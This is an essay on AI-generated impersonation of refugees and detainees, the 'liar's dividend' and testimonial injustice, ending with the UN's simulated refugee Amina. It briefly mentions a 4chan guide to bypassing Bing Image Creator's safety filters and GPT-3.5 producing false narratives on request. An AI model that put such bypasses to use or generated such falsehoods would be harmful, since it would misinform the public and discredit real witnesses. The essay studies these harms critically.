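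A convincing version would need about 1,570 participants for each introduction, or 7,850 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two of the introductions. Comparing one group's loss with another's could take more participants. The experiment would also need new recordings, because the speakers in the clips that Navajas Fernández and colleagues used talk about their acquaintances and don't testify as members of a group. Those clips come from a database of 80 speakers, divided equally between Black and white people and between men and women.

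Participants could agree in advance to see some misleading material, which the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment never got to do. The hardest part may come afterwards, when the researchers would have to tell everyone which detainees were fake. If awareness of fakes lowers trust, this would spread the harm they were trying to measure. They could tell participants the true share of genuine speakers at the same time, then contact them again a few weeks later to find out whether trust in real detainees had recovered.

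## The liar's dividend

Someone accused of wrongdoing can benefit from the existence of fakes by dismissing real evidence as fake. Suppose a former detainee posts a video about guards who withheld medicine, and the company that runs the detention centre replies that activists generated her with AI. If viewers believe the company, or just become unsure, it escapes some of the blame. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) named this benefit the "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes*, a survey of the harm that realistic fake recordings could do.

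Unlike spillover, the liar's dividend requires someone with a motive to call true evidence fake. A viewer who has read about hoaxes may doubt real detainees unprompted, whereas the company prompts him to doubt one particular woman. In the belief model, the company is trying to lower his estimate of how many apparent detainees are genuine, which is easier if he already knows of some fakes.

Chesney and Citron point out that once people have been warned that anyone can fake a deepfake video, they will more readily believe a liar who says a real video is fake. A campaign to teach the public about AI-generated refugees could therefore help anyone who wants to dismiss a genuine refugee.

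### Politicians who call true stories fake

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether the tactic works for politicians. In five survey experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, they told 15,287 American adults about a real scandal involving one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. Each had made an embarrassing or offensive remark, and most of the remarks were about race, ethnicity or gender. Some participants read a transcript and others watched the clip.

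In four of the experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or a false claim, written by the researchers, that the story was fake. One version of the claim said that nobody can know what's true when there is so much misinformation. The other tried to rally supporters by blaming the politician's opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

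| False claim | Written reports, four experiments combined | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to uncertainty | +0.17 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Rallying supporters | +0.21 | No significant change | +0.14 |

The figures are changes in support, in standard deviations, compared with politicians who stayed silent. In the first experiment, 44% of participants who read a report and saw no response said they wouldn't support the politician. The share was 32% to 34% among those who also read a false claim.

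Neither claim worked against video in 2021. By late 2022, rallying supporters had some effect, and Schiff and colleagues offer several possible reasons: more participants had heard of deepfakes, the American midterm elections had just taken place, and a different survey company had recruited the sample. The difference between text and video may also be partly due to wording. Politicians in the text condition only had to deny a story, but those in the video condition had to claim that someone had made a deepfake, which may sound less likely.

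It is less clear that the claims made people doubt the scandals. In the last experiment, 44% of participants who saw no response believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with about 35% of those who read a false claim. Earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question, found no significant change in belief. Some participants may have accepted the story but liked a politician who fought back. Similarly, a guard might keep his job because people admire his defiance, even if they believe the detainee.

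Another experiment compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. The appeal to uncertainty won 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. It won 0.06 more than the plain denial, a difference that could easily be chance.

The false claims didn't lower participants' general trust in the media compared with no response. This suggests that calling one true story fake can benefit the liar without making people distrust the media in general. But at most a third of the participants who saw no response trusted the media, so trust had little room to fall.

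All of these data predate today's realistic AI video, a limitation that Williamson also stresses in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*. The researchers themselves suggest in Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* that false claims about video may become more effective as people learn about deepfakes.

A newer experiment by Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) points in that direction. Participants saw video evidence of a potential political scandal, followed by either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. They rated the politician's leadership ability higher after the false claim. However, an apology admits the misconduct, so it is easier to beat than silence. Viewers might also see a politician who refuses to apologise as a stronger leader, even if they know the video is real. The result is therefore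 only weak evidence that video can no longer expose a liar.

### Recordings as a check on testimony

The philosopher Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings help keep ordinary testimony honest, sometimes by correcting a false statement. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexually harassing her during an interview. He denied it, and she released a recording from her phone. Fukuda replied that he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because he only heard his own voice through his body. The public was unconvinced, and he soon had to resign.

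According to Rini, recordings more often work by deterrence. People describe public events more truthfully when they know a camera may have caught what happened. Both effects depend on audiences trusting recordings more than they trust the people involved. Rini fears that a series of public disputes over whether recordings are real would end that trust. Audiences would then treat a video like a person's word and judge it by the reputation of whoever made it.

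Marginalised speakers would lose more than most if people stopped trusting recordings, since their reputation often counts for less. Rini notes that phone videos of police brutality have helped Black Americans confront a public that didn't believe them. If people doubted those videos, witnesses would lose their best evidence, and police officers would have less reason to write truthful reports.

Rini acknowledges that these predictions are speculative, and gives no measurements showing that recordings have made people more honest. One objection is that testimony survived Photoshop, even though everyone learned that photographs were easy to alter. Rini replies that people could still check a doubtful photograph against a video, but have nothing similar to check a video against. A faker may also be able to produce a second clip from another angle as soon as someone asks for corroboration. *Deepfakes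 and Democracy* (2025) argues against this pessimism about elections, but calls Rini's defence of it the most detailed so far.

Recordings mainly discourage people from lying about public events, as Rini also says. A rape in a private home is rarely filmed, so many survivors never had this protection to lose.

### From politicians to marginalised witnesses

None of the scandal experiments used a survivor or a refugee as the source of the accusation. The argument that false claims of fakery would also work against such witnesses, and perhaps work better, has three premises:

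- The people they accuse gain from denying the accusation.
- The witnesses have little proof apart from their own word.
- Their audience already doubts members of their group.

Officials' behaviour supports the premise about motive. In 2017 Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos. Bashar al-Assad, then president of Syria, dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying "You can forge anything these days". Schiff and colleagues drew on both remarks when they wrote the appeal to uncertainty.

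While Dastis and Assad disputed evidence about events, AI also lets the accused deny that a witness exists. Everyone knew the politicians in the experiments were real, but most viewers know a refugee only from her posts. If they decide she is AI-generated, they can ignore everything she says, including details that a guard would struggle to rebut one by one.

A refugee's written account is in a similar position to the newspaper reports that politicians successfully denied. Video of her speaking differs from the scandal clips, which showed the misconduct itself. A viewer who accepted that a scandal clip was real had seen the politician make the remark. A real video of a detainee shows only that she described what the guards did. Viewers still have to take her word for it, so video probably protects her less than the scandal experiments suggest.

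Schiff and colleagues removed most signs of which news organisation had reported each scandal, so participants had no particular source to trust. By contrast, viewers may find it harder to dismiss a woman who gives her name and shows her face, unless someone persuades them that AI generated both.

### Witnesses with little proof

After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Emma González, a student survivor, appeared in a video tearing up a shooting target. Someone altered the image to show González tearing up the US Constitution. Chesney and Citron explain that people could expose the fake quickly because the original was already in wide circulation and journalists were watching closely. Many people still believed it. A detainee whose only video shows her own face has no better-known original to point to.

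Footage from victims and bystanders is particularly important to the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. In 2017 the court issued a warrant for the arrest of Mahmoud Al-Werfalli over alleged executions in Libya, relying partly on videos from social media. In *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, Dashti (2026) examines what judges should do when a party objects that such evidence might be AI-generated. He calls this objection "synthetic doubt".

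An objection can help the accused even if the judges reject it, because it may delay the trial and force the other side into an expensive dispute between experts. Well-funded institutions can afford this more easily than victims' lawyers, witnesses or local journalists. Genuine footage is also easy to attack. Messaging apps often strip out the data that helps show when and where someone filmed a video, and platforms may delete violent posts before investigators can save them. Detection software is least reliable on material from wars, which is often blurred, noisy and in a language other than English.

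Dashti proposes a test with three steps. First, whoever offers a video explains where it came from and how they preserved it. Anyone who then suggests that it is synthetic has to give a specific reason, such as conflicting versions, and can't simply say that deepfakes exist. If the reason is good enough, the judges examine the video more closely, especially if it is central to the case.

The proposal also has to protect defendants, since some of their objections will be correct. The court's founding treaty forbids shifting the burden of proof onto the accused, so a defendant would only have to give a reason for doubt, not prove that the video was fake. Dashti would ask for less from a defendant who has no access to the original file.

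Judges at the court have not yet ruled on a fully developed objection of this kind, so it is unclear how well the test would work. A witness has even less protection outside a courtroom. A company can claim on social media that a detainee's video is AI-generated without giving a reason, and its followers may never hear her reply.

### Audiences that want to doubt

Prejudice gives some audiences a reason to welcome the claim that a witness is fake. Two episodes from Sudan suggest that what people want to believe can strongly affect whether they accept such a claim, although neither involved footage from a victim. War broke out there in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group.

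That June, someone leaked a recording in which the politician Mubarak Ardol and others made embarrassing comments about the 2018 revolution and well-known political leaders. Ardol said the recording was AI-generated, but investigations found that it was authentic. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, coded 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's statement and found that 91.4% expressed distrust of it and 1.9% expressed trust.

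The most common reason for believing the recording was real was that it was too complicated for AI to have made, with overlapping voices, local slang and private jokes. This was a reasonable argument in 2023, but it is much weaker now. Others cited Ardol's bad reputation or said he was too unimportant for anyone to bother faking. People might once have believed an unknown refugee because she also seemed too unimportant to fake, but this helps her little now that an impersonator can easily invent hundreds of unknown refugees.

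The other false claim was much more successful. Early in the war, army supporters spread a rumour that Hemedti, the leader of the Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that new videos of him were AI-generated. The fact-checking organisation Beam Reports later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after hearing the rumour, and 47.4% thought the video was fake or weren't sure. Mohamed suggests that many people wanted the rumour to be true because they thought Hemedti deserved to die or hoped his death would end the war.

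Mohamed concludes that people relied more on their political sympathies and their opinion of the source than on any skill at detecting AI. Reactions to an actual deepfake suggest the same. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted an AI-generated recording in which the army's commander seemed to plan attacks on civilians. Most commenters distrusted the post, but only about a tenth of the reasons they gave concerned AI. They more often attacked the presenter's motives.

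This is a small body of evidence. The most-liked replies to a post don't represent the Sudanese public, and the "distrusting" label covered doubts about the caption as well as the recording. But if Ardol failed because his audience distrusted him, a prison guard might succeed with people who trust guards more than detainees. The American experiments partly fit this, since blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among members of the other party.

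### Whether AI only supplies the excuse

A sceptic could reply that people have always rejected evidence they dislike, and that AI only gives them a new excuse. Dastis and Assad rejected evidence before AI video was convincing. Chesney and Citron themselves call deepfakes a "convenient excuse" for people inclined to do this. The scandal experiments also did not show that calling a story misinformation works better than simply denying it.

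The objection is probably right about people who have already made up their minds, but it is less convincing about everyone else. In the experiments, false claims also won support from members of the opposing party, who had no partisan reason to want an excuse. When Schiff and colleagues followed one false claim with a fact-check, the politician's gain disappeared, which would be surprising if participants had only been looking for a reason to forgive. However, that gain was small to begin with, at 0.08 standard deviations. Plain denials may themselves work better now that people expect misinformation, so their similar success does not prove that fakes make no difference.

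Claiming that a detainee is AI-generated is also a better excuse for a guard than claiming that she is lying. If he calls her a liar, people can ask why she would lie and whether other detainees describe the same thing. Other detainees' accounts help her less against the claim that she is AI-generated, because one operator could have invented them all. The guard can thus cite several women's agreement as a reason to suspect them.

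Nobody has measured how much this adds. Researchers would have to show people the same genuine testimony from a refugee, followed either by "she is lying" or by "she is AI-generated", and compare how many still believed her. For now, a case like Fukuda's best illustrates the change. In 2018 he could only say that he didn't recognise his own voice. An official in his position today could say that the reporter had cloned it, and even people with no wish to protect him might hesitate to believe the recording.

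## Whether the loss of credibility is a testimonial injustice

A speaker can lose credibility without anyone treating her badly. A listener who hesitates over a truthful reporter's genuine recording because he knows that software can clone voices may be doing his honest best. Whether he wrongs her, someone else does, or she is just unlucky depends on what makes a loss of credibility unjust.

### Fricker's account

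Most discussion starts from the philosopher Miranda Fricker's work. In *Testimonial Injustice* (2007), a chapter of her book *Epistemic Injustice*, she argues that a speaker suffers testimonial injustice when a hearer gives them too little credibility because of prejudice about their identity.

Her main example is Tom Robinson's trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Robinson, a young Black man in Alabama in 1935, is accused of raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. Whoever beat her led with his left fist, but Robinson's left arm is disabled. The prosecutor asks why he used to do odd jobs for her without pay, and Robinson truthfully answers that he felt sorry for her. The white jurors can't accept that a Black man might pity a white person, so his honesty makes them trust him less. They find him guilty, and guards later shoot him dead, supposedly as he tries to escape.

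Fricker stresses that the jurors sincerely believe Robinson is lying, because prejudice has distorted their judgement. She calls his case systematic because the same prejudice also harms him at work, in law and everywhere else. Journal referees who unfairly distrust a research method might also commit testimonial injustice, but it would be "incidental", because the prejudice wouldn't affect the rest of the researchers' lives.

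Maitra (2010) explains in *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice* that, for Fricker, a prejudiced judgement resists contrary evidence because the person has some emotional stake in it. A false belief is therefore not enough for prejudice, and even a true generalisation can be prejudiced if the person would have kept it whatever the evidence showed.

Fricker does not count innocent errors as testimonial injustice. She imagines an ethicist who looks up an academic online, finds his name under medical sciences and takes him for a medic. He is in fact an ethicist who works in a medical department. When he criticises a theory in ethics, the hearer gives his opinion less weight than she would if she knew this. He suffers a credibility deficit, but Fricker thinks the hearer does him no injustice, because the "ethical poison" of testimonial injustice has to come from something morally bad in the hearer's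 judgement. Fricker would say the same if the hearer had searched carelessly.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that impersonation leads to testimonial injustice runs as follows:

1. Because impostors exist, hearers give a genuine speaker less credibility than her honesty and knowledge warrant.
2. They do this because of her social identity.
3. Losing credibility for that reason wrongs her as a knower, meaning someone who can tell others what she knows.
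4. She therefore suffers a testimonial injustice.

The first premise is true in the detainee example, where even a well-informed hearer's belief falls from 0.79 to 0.76 if 5% of apparent detainees are fake. However, Fricker says that a hearer is obliged to match credibility to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth. A hearer who can't tell detainees from impostors does this when he settles on 0.76, so a genuine detainee's credibility deficit doesn't show that the hearer has done anything wrong.

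The second premise is less secure. Robinson's jurors think that Black men lie. A hearer who suspects that a detainee is AI-generated doubts whether she is a detainee, and needn't think badly of detainees to do so, just as a shopkeeper can check whether a £50 note is forged without distrusting £50 notes in general. Her identity still matters if he wouldn't have the same doubt about a city professional, but no published experiment has shown that fakes reduce trust in one group more than in another.

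The third premise rests on the importance of being able to share knowledge. According to Maitra's summary, Fricker thinks this ability is so central to human value that prejudice degrades people as human beings when it deprives them of it. This is convincing in Robinson's case. It is less clear in the detainee's case, since a hearer may want to know whether she is real precisely because he would take a real detainee's word seriously.

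### The hearer who reasons well

Suppose a hearer knows that a fifth of apparent detainees online are fake, so he gives a real detainee's report a credence of 0.66. He would discount lighthouse keepers in the same way if a fifth of those online were fake, and he would give the detainee full credibility if someone he trusted vouched for her. He therefore seems to hold no prejudice against refugees, and impostors would mislead him more often if he made no allowance for them.

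Maitra describes similar cases that Fricker considers elsewhere in her book, including a sincere man who looks shifty because he is shy and an honest used-car salesman. In Fricker's words, a hearer who doubts such a speaker because of a reliable, unprejudiced generalisation "has not put a foot wrong". She thinks that testimonial injustice would otherwise be too easy to commit.

The detainee is in much the same position as the honest salesman. The difference is that real salesmen gave his trade its reputation, while people who have never been detained are damaging the reputation of detainees. She therefore has a stronger complaint than he does, but mainly against the impersonators.

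Maitra thinks Fricker excuses hearers too easily. She imagines a police officer who dismisses a rape victim's report because the victim seems shifty, without checking whether she is lying. Even if shiftiness is a reliable sign of lying, he seems to wrong her. Maitra contrasts him with Zara, who deletes an article because its author supports the Tea Party, a conservative American movement. Zara may be prejudiced, but Maitra thinks she does the author no injustice, because she didn't owe him a careful hearing.

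Maitra suggests that what a hearer owes a speaker depends on their relationship, what is at stake and what else the hearer could have done. On this view, a man who sees the detainee's post while scrolling on a bus can doubt it and move on. An official who inspects detention centres can't leave it there, because she has a duty to find out whether the post is true and could ask for dates and medical records. The share of fakes online may justify her initial doubt, but it doesn't justify closing the case without checking.

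### Prejudice about who is fake

Defenders of the argument can accept Fricker's definition but deny that many hearers reason so well. If people overestimate the number of fake refugees because they already distrust refugees, the unwarranted part of the discount comes from prejudice, and the detainee suffers testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense.

This is the simplest reply, but nobody seems to have tested whether distrust of a group has this effect, and news about exposed hoaxes can mislead unprejudiced people too.

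Maitra's examples help separate innocent overestimates from prejudiced ones. David thinks Black people are lazy because many of the Black residents in his building are unemployed. He would change his mind if he met his other Black neighbours, but he avoids them because he dislikes Black people. Paul has met only a handful of women and concludes from them that women can't think abstractly. Neither man resists contrary evidence, so neither is prejudiced on Fricker's official definition. Maitra argues that David is prejudiced anyway, and that Paul is too if dislike or disrespect made him generalise so quickly. A hearer who decides after three news stories that half of all refugees online are fake may be like Paul. Whether he is prejudiced depends on whether three stories about fake accountants would have persuaded him as easily.

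Even an accurate estimate can conceal prejudice if someone applies it to the wrong person. Smith (2025), in *Accurate Stereotypes and Testimonial Injustice*, describes Elsie, a football fan who has just been to a match and is wearing her team's shirt in a pub. The men around her ignore her point about the referee, then discuss it eagerly when a man repeats it. Even if fewer women than men go to matches, that is irrelevant to Elsie, who was there. Smith suggests that prejudice may explain why the men overlook this.

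Suppose a newspaper has confirmed that a woman was held at a detention centre, but a reader still doubts that she exists because a fifth of apparent detainees are fake. That figure is right for unchecked accounts, but it doesn't apply to hers because the newspaper has confirmed her detention. If the reader wouldn't make the same mistake about a banker, prejudice is a likely explanation.

Smith also argues that when a stereotype is true because of prejudice in society, people who rely on it have very likely absorbed the prejudice themselves. This argument is less convincing for impersonation. Fake detainees may be common because a few people found them profitable, and a hearer who knows they are common needn't share any of their creators' attitudes.

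### Moral encroachment

Moral encroachment is the view that the moral seriousness of a mistake can raise the amount of evidence a person needs to be justified in believing something. Suppose nine out of ten women on a hospital ward are nurses. A visitor who assumes that the woman approaching him is a nurse will usually be right, but if she is a surgeon, he has made a mistake that people have probably made about her all her life. Defenders of moral encroachment can say that the percentage alone doesn't justify his belief about her, although the same percentage would justify a guess about which bus is coming.

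Someone might need to know more than the percentage of self-described detainees who are AI impersonations before concluding that a particular one is. If he is wrong, he has dismissed a real person's account of mistreatment because of the group she belongs to, and perhaps nobody will investigate the guards.

Critics of moral encroachment reply that the harm a mistake would cause can't change how likely a belief is to be true. They can agree that the visitor should ask the woman what she does, but they would call this a rule about behaviour, not about what his evidence supports. The same principle might also require more evidence before anyone believes the detainee, because a false accusation could ruin an innocent guard's life.

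Moral encroachment also fits outright beliefs better than degrees of confidence. A hearer whose confidence in the report is 0.66 hasn't concluded that the detainee is fake, and may not have dismissed her. A defender of moral encroachment could say that the hearer's confidence should be higher, but would then have to explain how much higher, and why the hearer should disregard impostors he knows exist.

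Moral encroachment is therefore more useful against people who dismiss the detainee outright than against people who give her slightly less credibility. Its defenders and critics can often agree about what someone with the power to help her should do. Maitra's police officer should look for more evidence before sending the victim away, whether failing to look makes his belief unjustified or only his conduct wrong.

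### Injustice without a prejudiced hearer

Some philosophers think a society can treat a speaker unjustly even when no individual hearer is at fault. In *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, Anderson (2012) argues that justice should govern the systems through which people gather and assess testimony, as well as the habits of individual hearers.

Christman (2012), in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson*, describes three of the mechanisms Anderson has in mind. People may have unequal access to the signs that hearers use to judge credibility. Hearers may favour members of their own group. Hearers may also have a "shared reality bias", a tendency to see things as the people around them do. In each case, individuals may act innocently but together produce an unjust result. For example, employers who treat a degree as a sign of competence may have no prejudice against people whom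 society has kept out of university.

Unequal access to signs of credibility matters particularly for impersonation, because hearers who worry about fakes may sensibly look for a long-established account, a known employer or press coverage. A city professional may have all three, while a recently released detainee may have none. Segregation makes this worse, because most people who read about detention centres have probably never met a former detainee and so depend on strangers' posts, which impostors can easily fake.

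Maitra gives a starker example of an innocent hearer, although she uses it to question Fricker's account, not to support Anderson's. Simon is an employer in a segregated society that gives Black people little schooling. Arthur, a Black man who has taught himself accounting, applies to him for a job, and Simon wrongly doubts that he can do it. Simon's generalisation is reliable and he would abandon it if the facts changed. But every other employer may reason the same way, so Arthur suffers much the same harm as the victim of a prejudiced employer. *Testimonial Injustice and the Puzzle of Hearer Culpability* likewise argues that a speaker can suffer testimonial injustice even when the hearer isn't culpable, and proposes redefining it so that wider structural factors count.

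Fricker has since moved towards this view. In a conference abstract in the University of Bristol's *Understanding Epistemic Injustice*, she credits Anderson with expanding the concept of testimonial injustice to include a structural form.

In *Epistemic injustice as distributive injustice* (2017), the philosopher David Coady argues that every kind of epistemic injustice Fricker describes is about unfair distribution, or can at least be usefully treated that way. Fricker had rejected this approach to credibility in 2007. She argued that credibility, unlike food or money, generally can't run short, so people don't have to compete for it. She also saw no puzzle about how to share it fairly, because each speaker should get as much as the evidence supports.

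Credibility can be scarce in some settings, however. Fricker herself calls Robinson's trial a "zero-sum contest", because jurors who believe him have to disbelieve Mayella Ewell. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) argues more generally that credibility can be finite, and that a hearer can wrong someone by giving too much of it as well as too little. Impersonation gives this argument some support, because when hearers can't tell detainees from impostors, detainees depend on a shared supply of trust that impostors use up.

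A distributive account still needs a standard of fairness. Giving everyone equal credibility won't work, because some people lie. A more plausible standard is that honest people from different groups should run roughly the same risk of being disbelieved. By this standard, detainees would have no distributive complaint if fakes reduced trust in city professionals just as much, although the impersonators would have harmed both groups.

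A thousand impostors would badly damage the credibility of a group as small as lighthouse keepers, but the damage would seem less unjust than the same loss among refugees. Fricker's idea of systematic injustice helps explain why. A lighthouse keeper whom strangers disbelieve online can still rent a flat and get a fair hearing from the police, while a refugee may already struggle to do either.

### The impersonator as wrongdoer

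Focusing on hearers and institutions can lead us to overlook the person who made the fake. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, use the term "manipulative testimonial injustice" for cases in which people deliberately use AI to fabricate falsehoods that discredit individuals or marginalised groups. One of their examples is a guide circulated on 4chan that explained how to bypass the safety filters of Microsoft's Bing Image Creator to make white supremacist memes. They argue that such images increase prejudice and make the ridiculed groups less credible.

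Kay and colleagues distinguish this from "amplified" testimonial injustice, in which a model repeats prejudices from its training data. In January 2023 the company NewsGuard gave 100 prompts based on known false stories to GPT-3.5, which produced false narratives for 80 of them. One was the conspiracy theory that the victims of the Parkland school shooting and their grieving relatives were paid "crisis actors". People were therefore accusing real survivors of being fake well before AI made fake survivors easy to generate.

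Fricker's courtroom example includes someone like the manipulator. The prosecutor, Mr Gilmer, knows what white jurors think of Black men and prompts them to think it. Fricker says Gilmer deliberately controls the jurors, who then stop Robinson from conveying what he knows. The maker of a food-benefit video does something similar by showing viewers a woman who fits what they already suspect.

Gilmer needed prejudiced jurors, but an impersonator can damage a detainee's credibility even among fair-minded hearers. The impersonator is like someone who turns a signpost round and is responsible for where drivers end up, though the drivers make no moral mistake in following it. This goes beyond Fricker's account, since she locates the fault in the hearer, but it explains how someone can wrong the detainee even when every hearer has reasoned well.

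Kay and colleagues' definition covers too few impersonators. Jarren's creator seems to have wanted subscribers, and the Zurich researchers wanted data about persuasion. Neither set out to discredit Aboriginal people or rape survivors. But someone who dumps waste in a river to save money still wrongs the people downstream, and impersonators can often foresee that audiences will become warier once the impersonation is exposed. Carelessness about this should be enough to make them blameworthy, though less so than malice would.

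Other impersonators may want to be caught. Rini thinks authoritarian governments often plant lies on social media intending people to discover them, a tactic she calls "weaponized skepticism". Citizens of a democracy learn a great deal from one another through networks that neither the state nor any powerful person controls. When they discover that some supposed fellow citizens were foreign trolls, and that they themselves helped spread the trolls' lies, they have a reason to stop relying on those networks.

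Rini's main evidence is Russian interference on social media. If her explanation is right, spillover would be the purpose of such a campaign, not a side effect, and journalists who exposed the fake accounts would unintentionally help to achieve it. But intentions are hard to prove. The Internet Research Agency's fake Black American accounts attracted a great deal of attention before they were exposed, so the agency had reason to run them even if it hoped nobody would find out.

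The victims also differ. Rini discusses distrust among citizens in general, whereas Kay and colleagues focus on marginalised groups. An exposed fake could cause both kinds of harm, for example if Americans became warier of all strangers online, and especially of Black activists.

### Three hearers

The accounts lead to different judgements about people who read the same post. Suppose that 95% of apparent detainees online are genuine, and that a genuine former detainee truthfully writes that guards withheld medicine.

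Ana knows the true share of apparent detainees who are fake, and her credence in the report is 0.76. She would treat any other group in the same way, so on Fricker's account she does the detainee no testimonial injustice. Moral encroachment places few demands on her either, since she hasn't dismissed anybody. The detainee's small loss of credibility may still be part of a structural injustice, and the impersonators have still wronged her. If half of all apparent detainees really were fake, Ana's credence would be only 0.50, and the detainee would lose far more credibility without Ana being any more to blame.

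However, a hearer can commit testimonial injustice even while giving a speaker exactly the credibility she merits, as Luzzi argues in *Testimonial Injustice Without Credibility Deficit (or Excess)*. In a later paper, Luzzi describes a hearer whose opposing prejudices cancel out. Someone who despised refugees but romanticised whistleblowers might arrive at Ana's 0.76 by luck.

Ben is accurate about other groups but thinks that only half of apparent detainees are genuine. His credence in the report is 0.50. He puts the chance that an impostor wrote the post at about 60%, when the true chance is about 7%. Fricker would call his mistake an innocent error if he just happened to read several stories about fake refugees, but if he dislikes refugees and was glad to believe the stories, he is probably committing testimonial injustice.

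Showing Ben the true share would help reveal which it is. If he insists that the people who did the counting must be activists, he looks prejudiced. If he accepts the figure, he isn't resisting evidence, but he may still resemble David, who avoided the people who would have changed his mind.

Carl runs the social media account of the company that owns the detention centre. He thinks the report is probably true, but replies that activists generated the woman with AI. He doesn't commit testimonial injustice as Fricker defines it, because he doesn't underestimate the detainee's credibility. Fricker says Robinson's jurors were not cynical in this way. Carl may not be prejudiced either, since he would say the same about anyone who accused the company.

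Carl still wrongs the detainee more plainly than Ben does. He lies about her and, like Gilmer, tries to stop others from believing what she knows. Kay and colleagues treat false accusations of fakery as a form of manipulative testimonial injustice. Their example is a Missouri congressional candidate who claimed that the video of George Floyd's murder was a deepfake. Their account describes Carl's reply better than Fricker's definition does.

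Many people who call a real speaker AI-generated are probably less cynical than Carl. They want her to be fake and persuade themselves that she is. Fricker's account does apply to them if prejudice is why they want her to be fake, because their wish makes them resist the evidence.

### Who has to repair the harm

If prejudiced hearers are the problem, they should correct their own judgement, an ability Fricker calls the virtue of testimonial justice. Kay and colleagues cite the related idea of "metadistrust", or distrusting one's own inclination to distrust marginalised people. This is good advice for Ben, who could ask himself why he so readily suspects refugees of being fake. It would mislead Ana, because her estimate is already right and raising it would make her more likely to believe impostors.

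Moral encroachment also places the duty on hearers, but requires them to look for evidence before they dismiss someone. Thousands of readers can't each investigate one detainee, and she couldn't answer them all if they tried. An inspector or a journalist could check her account once for everyone, so the duty makes most sense for people with that kind of job.

On the structural and distributive accounts, institutions have to act even if every hearer is blameless. *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* argues that police forces, juries and complaints panels need the virtue of testimonial justice too, because citizens aren't free unless they get a fair hearing when they contest wrongful treatment. A complaints panel could investigate every detainee's complaint in the same way, however many fake detainees were posting online. Anderson proposes integration, which would bring people from different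 groups together in the institutions that gather knowledge. Hearers who worked alongside refugees would depend less on strangers' posts.

Christman warns that such measures fail if the public doesn't share the values behind them, citing resentment of affirmative action in the United States as an example. Requiring officials to give refugees extra credibility might cause similar resentment. Requiring them to check a complaint before rejecting it would be easier to defend because it would protect everyone who complains.

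The impersonator has the clearest duty to repair the harm, whether or not any hearer is prejudiced. But stopping and confessing may not be enough, because the audience learns from the confession that someone who sounds like the detainee can be fake. An impersonator who had built a large following could also direct it to genuine speakers and give them the money the impersonation earned. Many impersonators are anonymous or live abroad, and nobody can make them do this. Unless an institution repairs the harm, the detainee will usually have to bear it.

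## Synthetic speakers openly presented as artificial

Some organisations build synthetic speakers and say plainly that they are artificial, so these characters fall outside the definition of synthetic impersonation. Openness doesn't remove every risk of spillover, since people in the MIT experiment knew they had watched AI videos and still became warier of human ones. But most objections to open personas would remain even if labels worked perfectly, because an artificial refugee can still misdescribe real refugees, take a place one of them could have filled, or make their accounts seem replaceable.

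### Ask Amina

In 2025, the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research put a simulated refugee online. Visitors to the Ask Amina website could hold a video conversation with Amina, a middle-aged character who had fled Darfur, in western Sudan, and now lived in the Metche camp in Chad. In 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, a reporter asked how Amina came to be there, and the avatar described a terrifying journey.

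The anthropologist Eduardo Albrecht, who led the project, describes the system in a working paper, *Does the United Nations need agents?* (2025). Software he calls an "anthropologist agent" gathered several dozen surveys, reports and articles about refugees in the region, and a similar amount of folklore, literature, religious texts, local news and social media posts. When a visitor asked a question, the system retrieved the most relevant passages, and an OpenAI language model turned them into a first-person answer.

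In *AI Agents in Global Governance* (2025), Albrecht suggests that AI proxies could give a "voice" to people whom international bodies rarely hear, such as communities in war zones and the very old. Albrecht argues that ordinary surveys are slow and often rely on untrained interpreters, and that people may tell aid workers whatever seems likely to bring help. In an epidemic or a war, interviewing may be too dangerous. An AI persona can answer at once and costs little, so an aid agency could use it to tell distant donors what a population needs.

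To test Amina, Albrecht took 20 questions from four surveys that the agent had not collected. He counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common answer among real respondents. Amina got 16 right and missed these four:

| Question | Survey result | Amina's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do you have anaemia? | Over 80% did | No diagnosis, but many in the camp are at risk |
| Are you vaccinated for measles? | 96.4% were | Not sure |
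| Have you received an education? | 77% of women had not | Yes |
| Did your children attend school in Sudan in 2023? | 54% of households said no | Yes |

The score is less impressive than it sounds. Twelve of the 20 questions were yes-or-no, and "yes" was the majority answer to ten of them. Always answering "yes" would have got ten of the twelve right, while Amina got eight. Some questions also overlapped. On one question, Amina named three of the four dangers listed and got credit because they included the most common one. Albrecht calls the test preliminary and warns that Amina may answer the same question differently another time.

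The scoring method would also give a persona a higher score for leaving people out. In one survey, 58% of respondents had borrowed money, so an Amina with a perfect score would always say she had borrowed, and her listeners would never hear the answer the other 42% gave.

### Misdescribing the people portrayed

Amina's two mistakes about schooling were to claim an education that most of the women she represents never had, and to say her children had gone to school in Sudan in a year when most households' children had not. Her mistake about measles could do more damage. She added that the camp had no proper health system and few opportunities for vaccination. A donor who believed this might pay for vaccines that nearly everyone had already received, while the camp was short of food.

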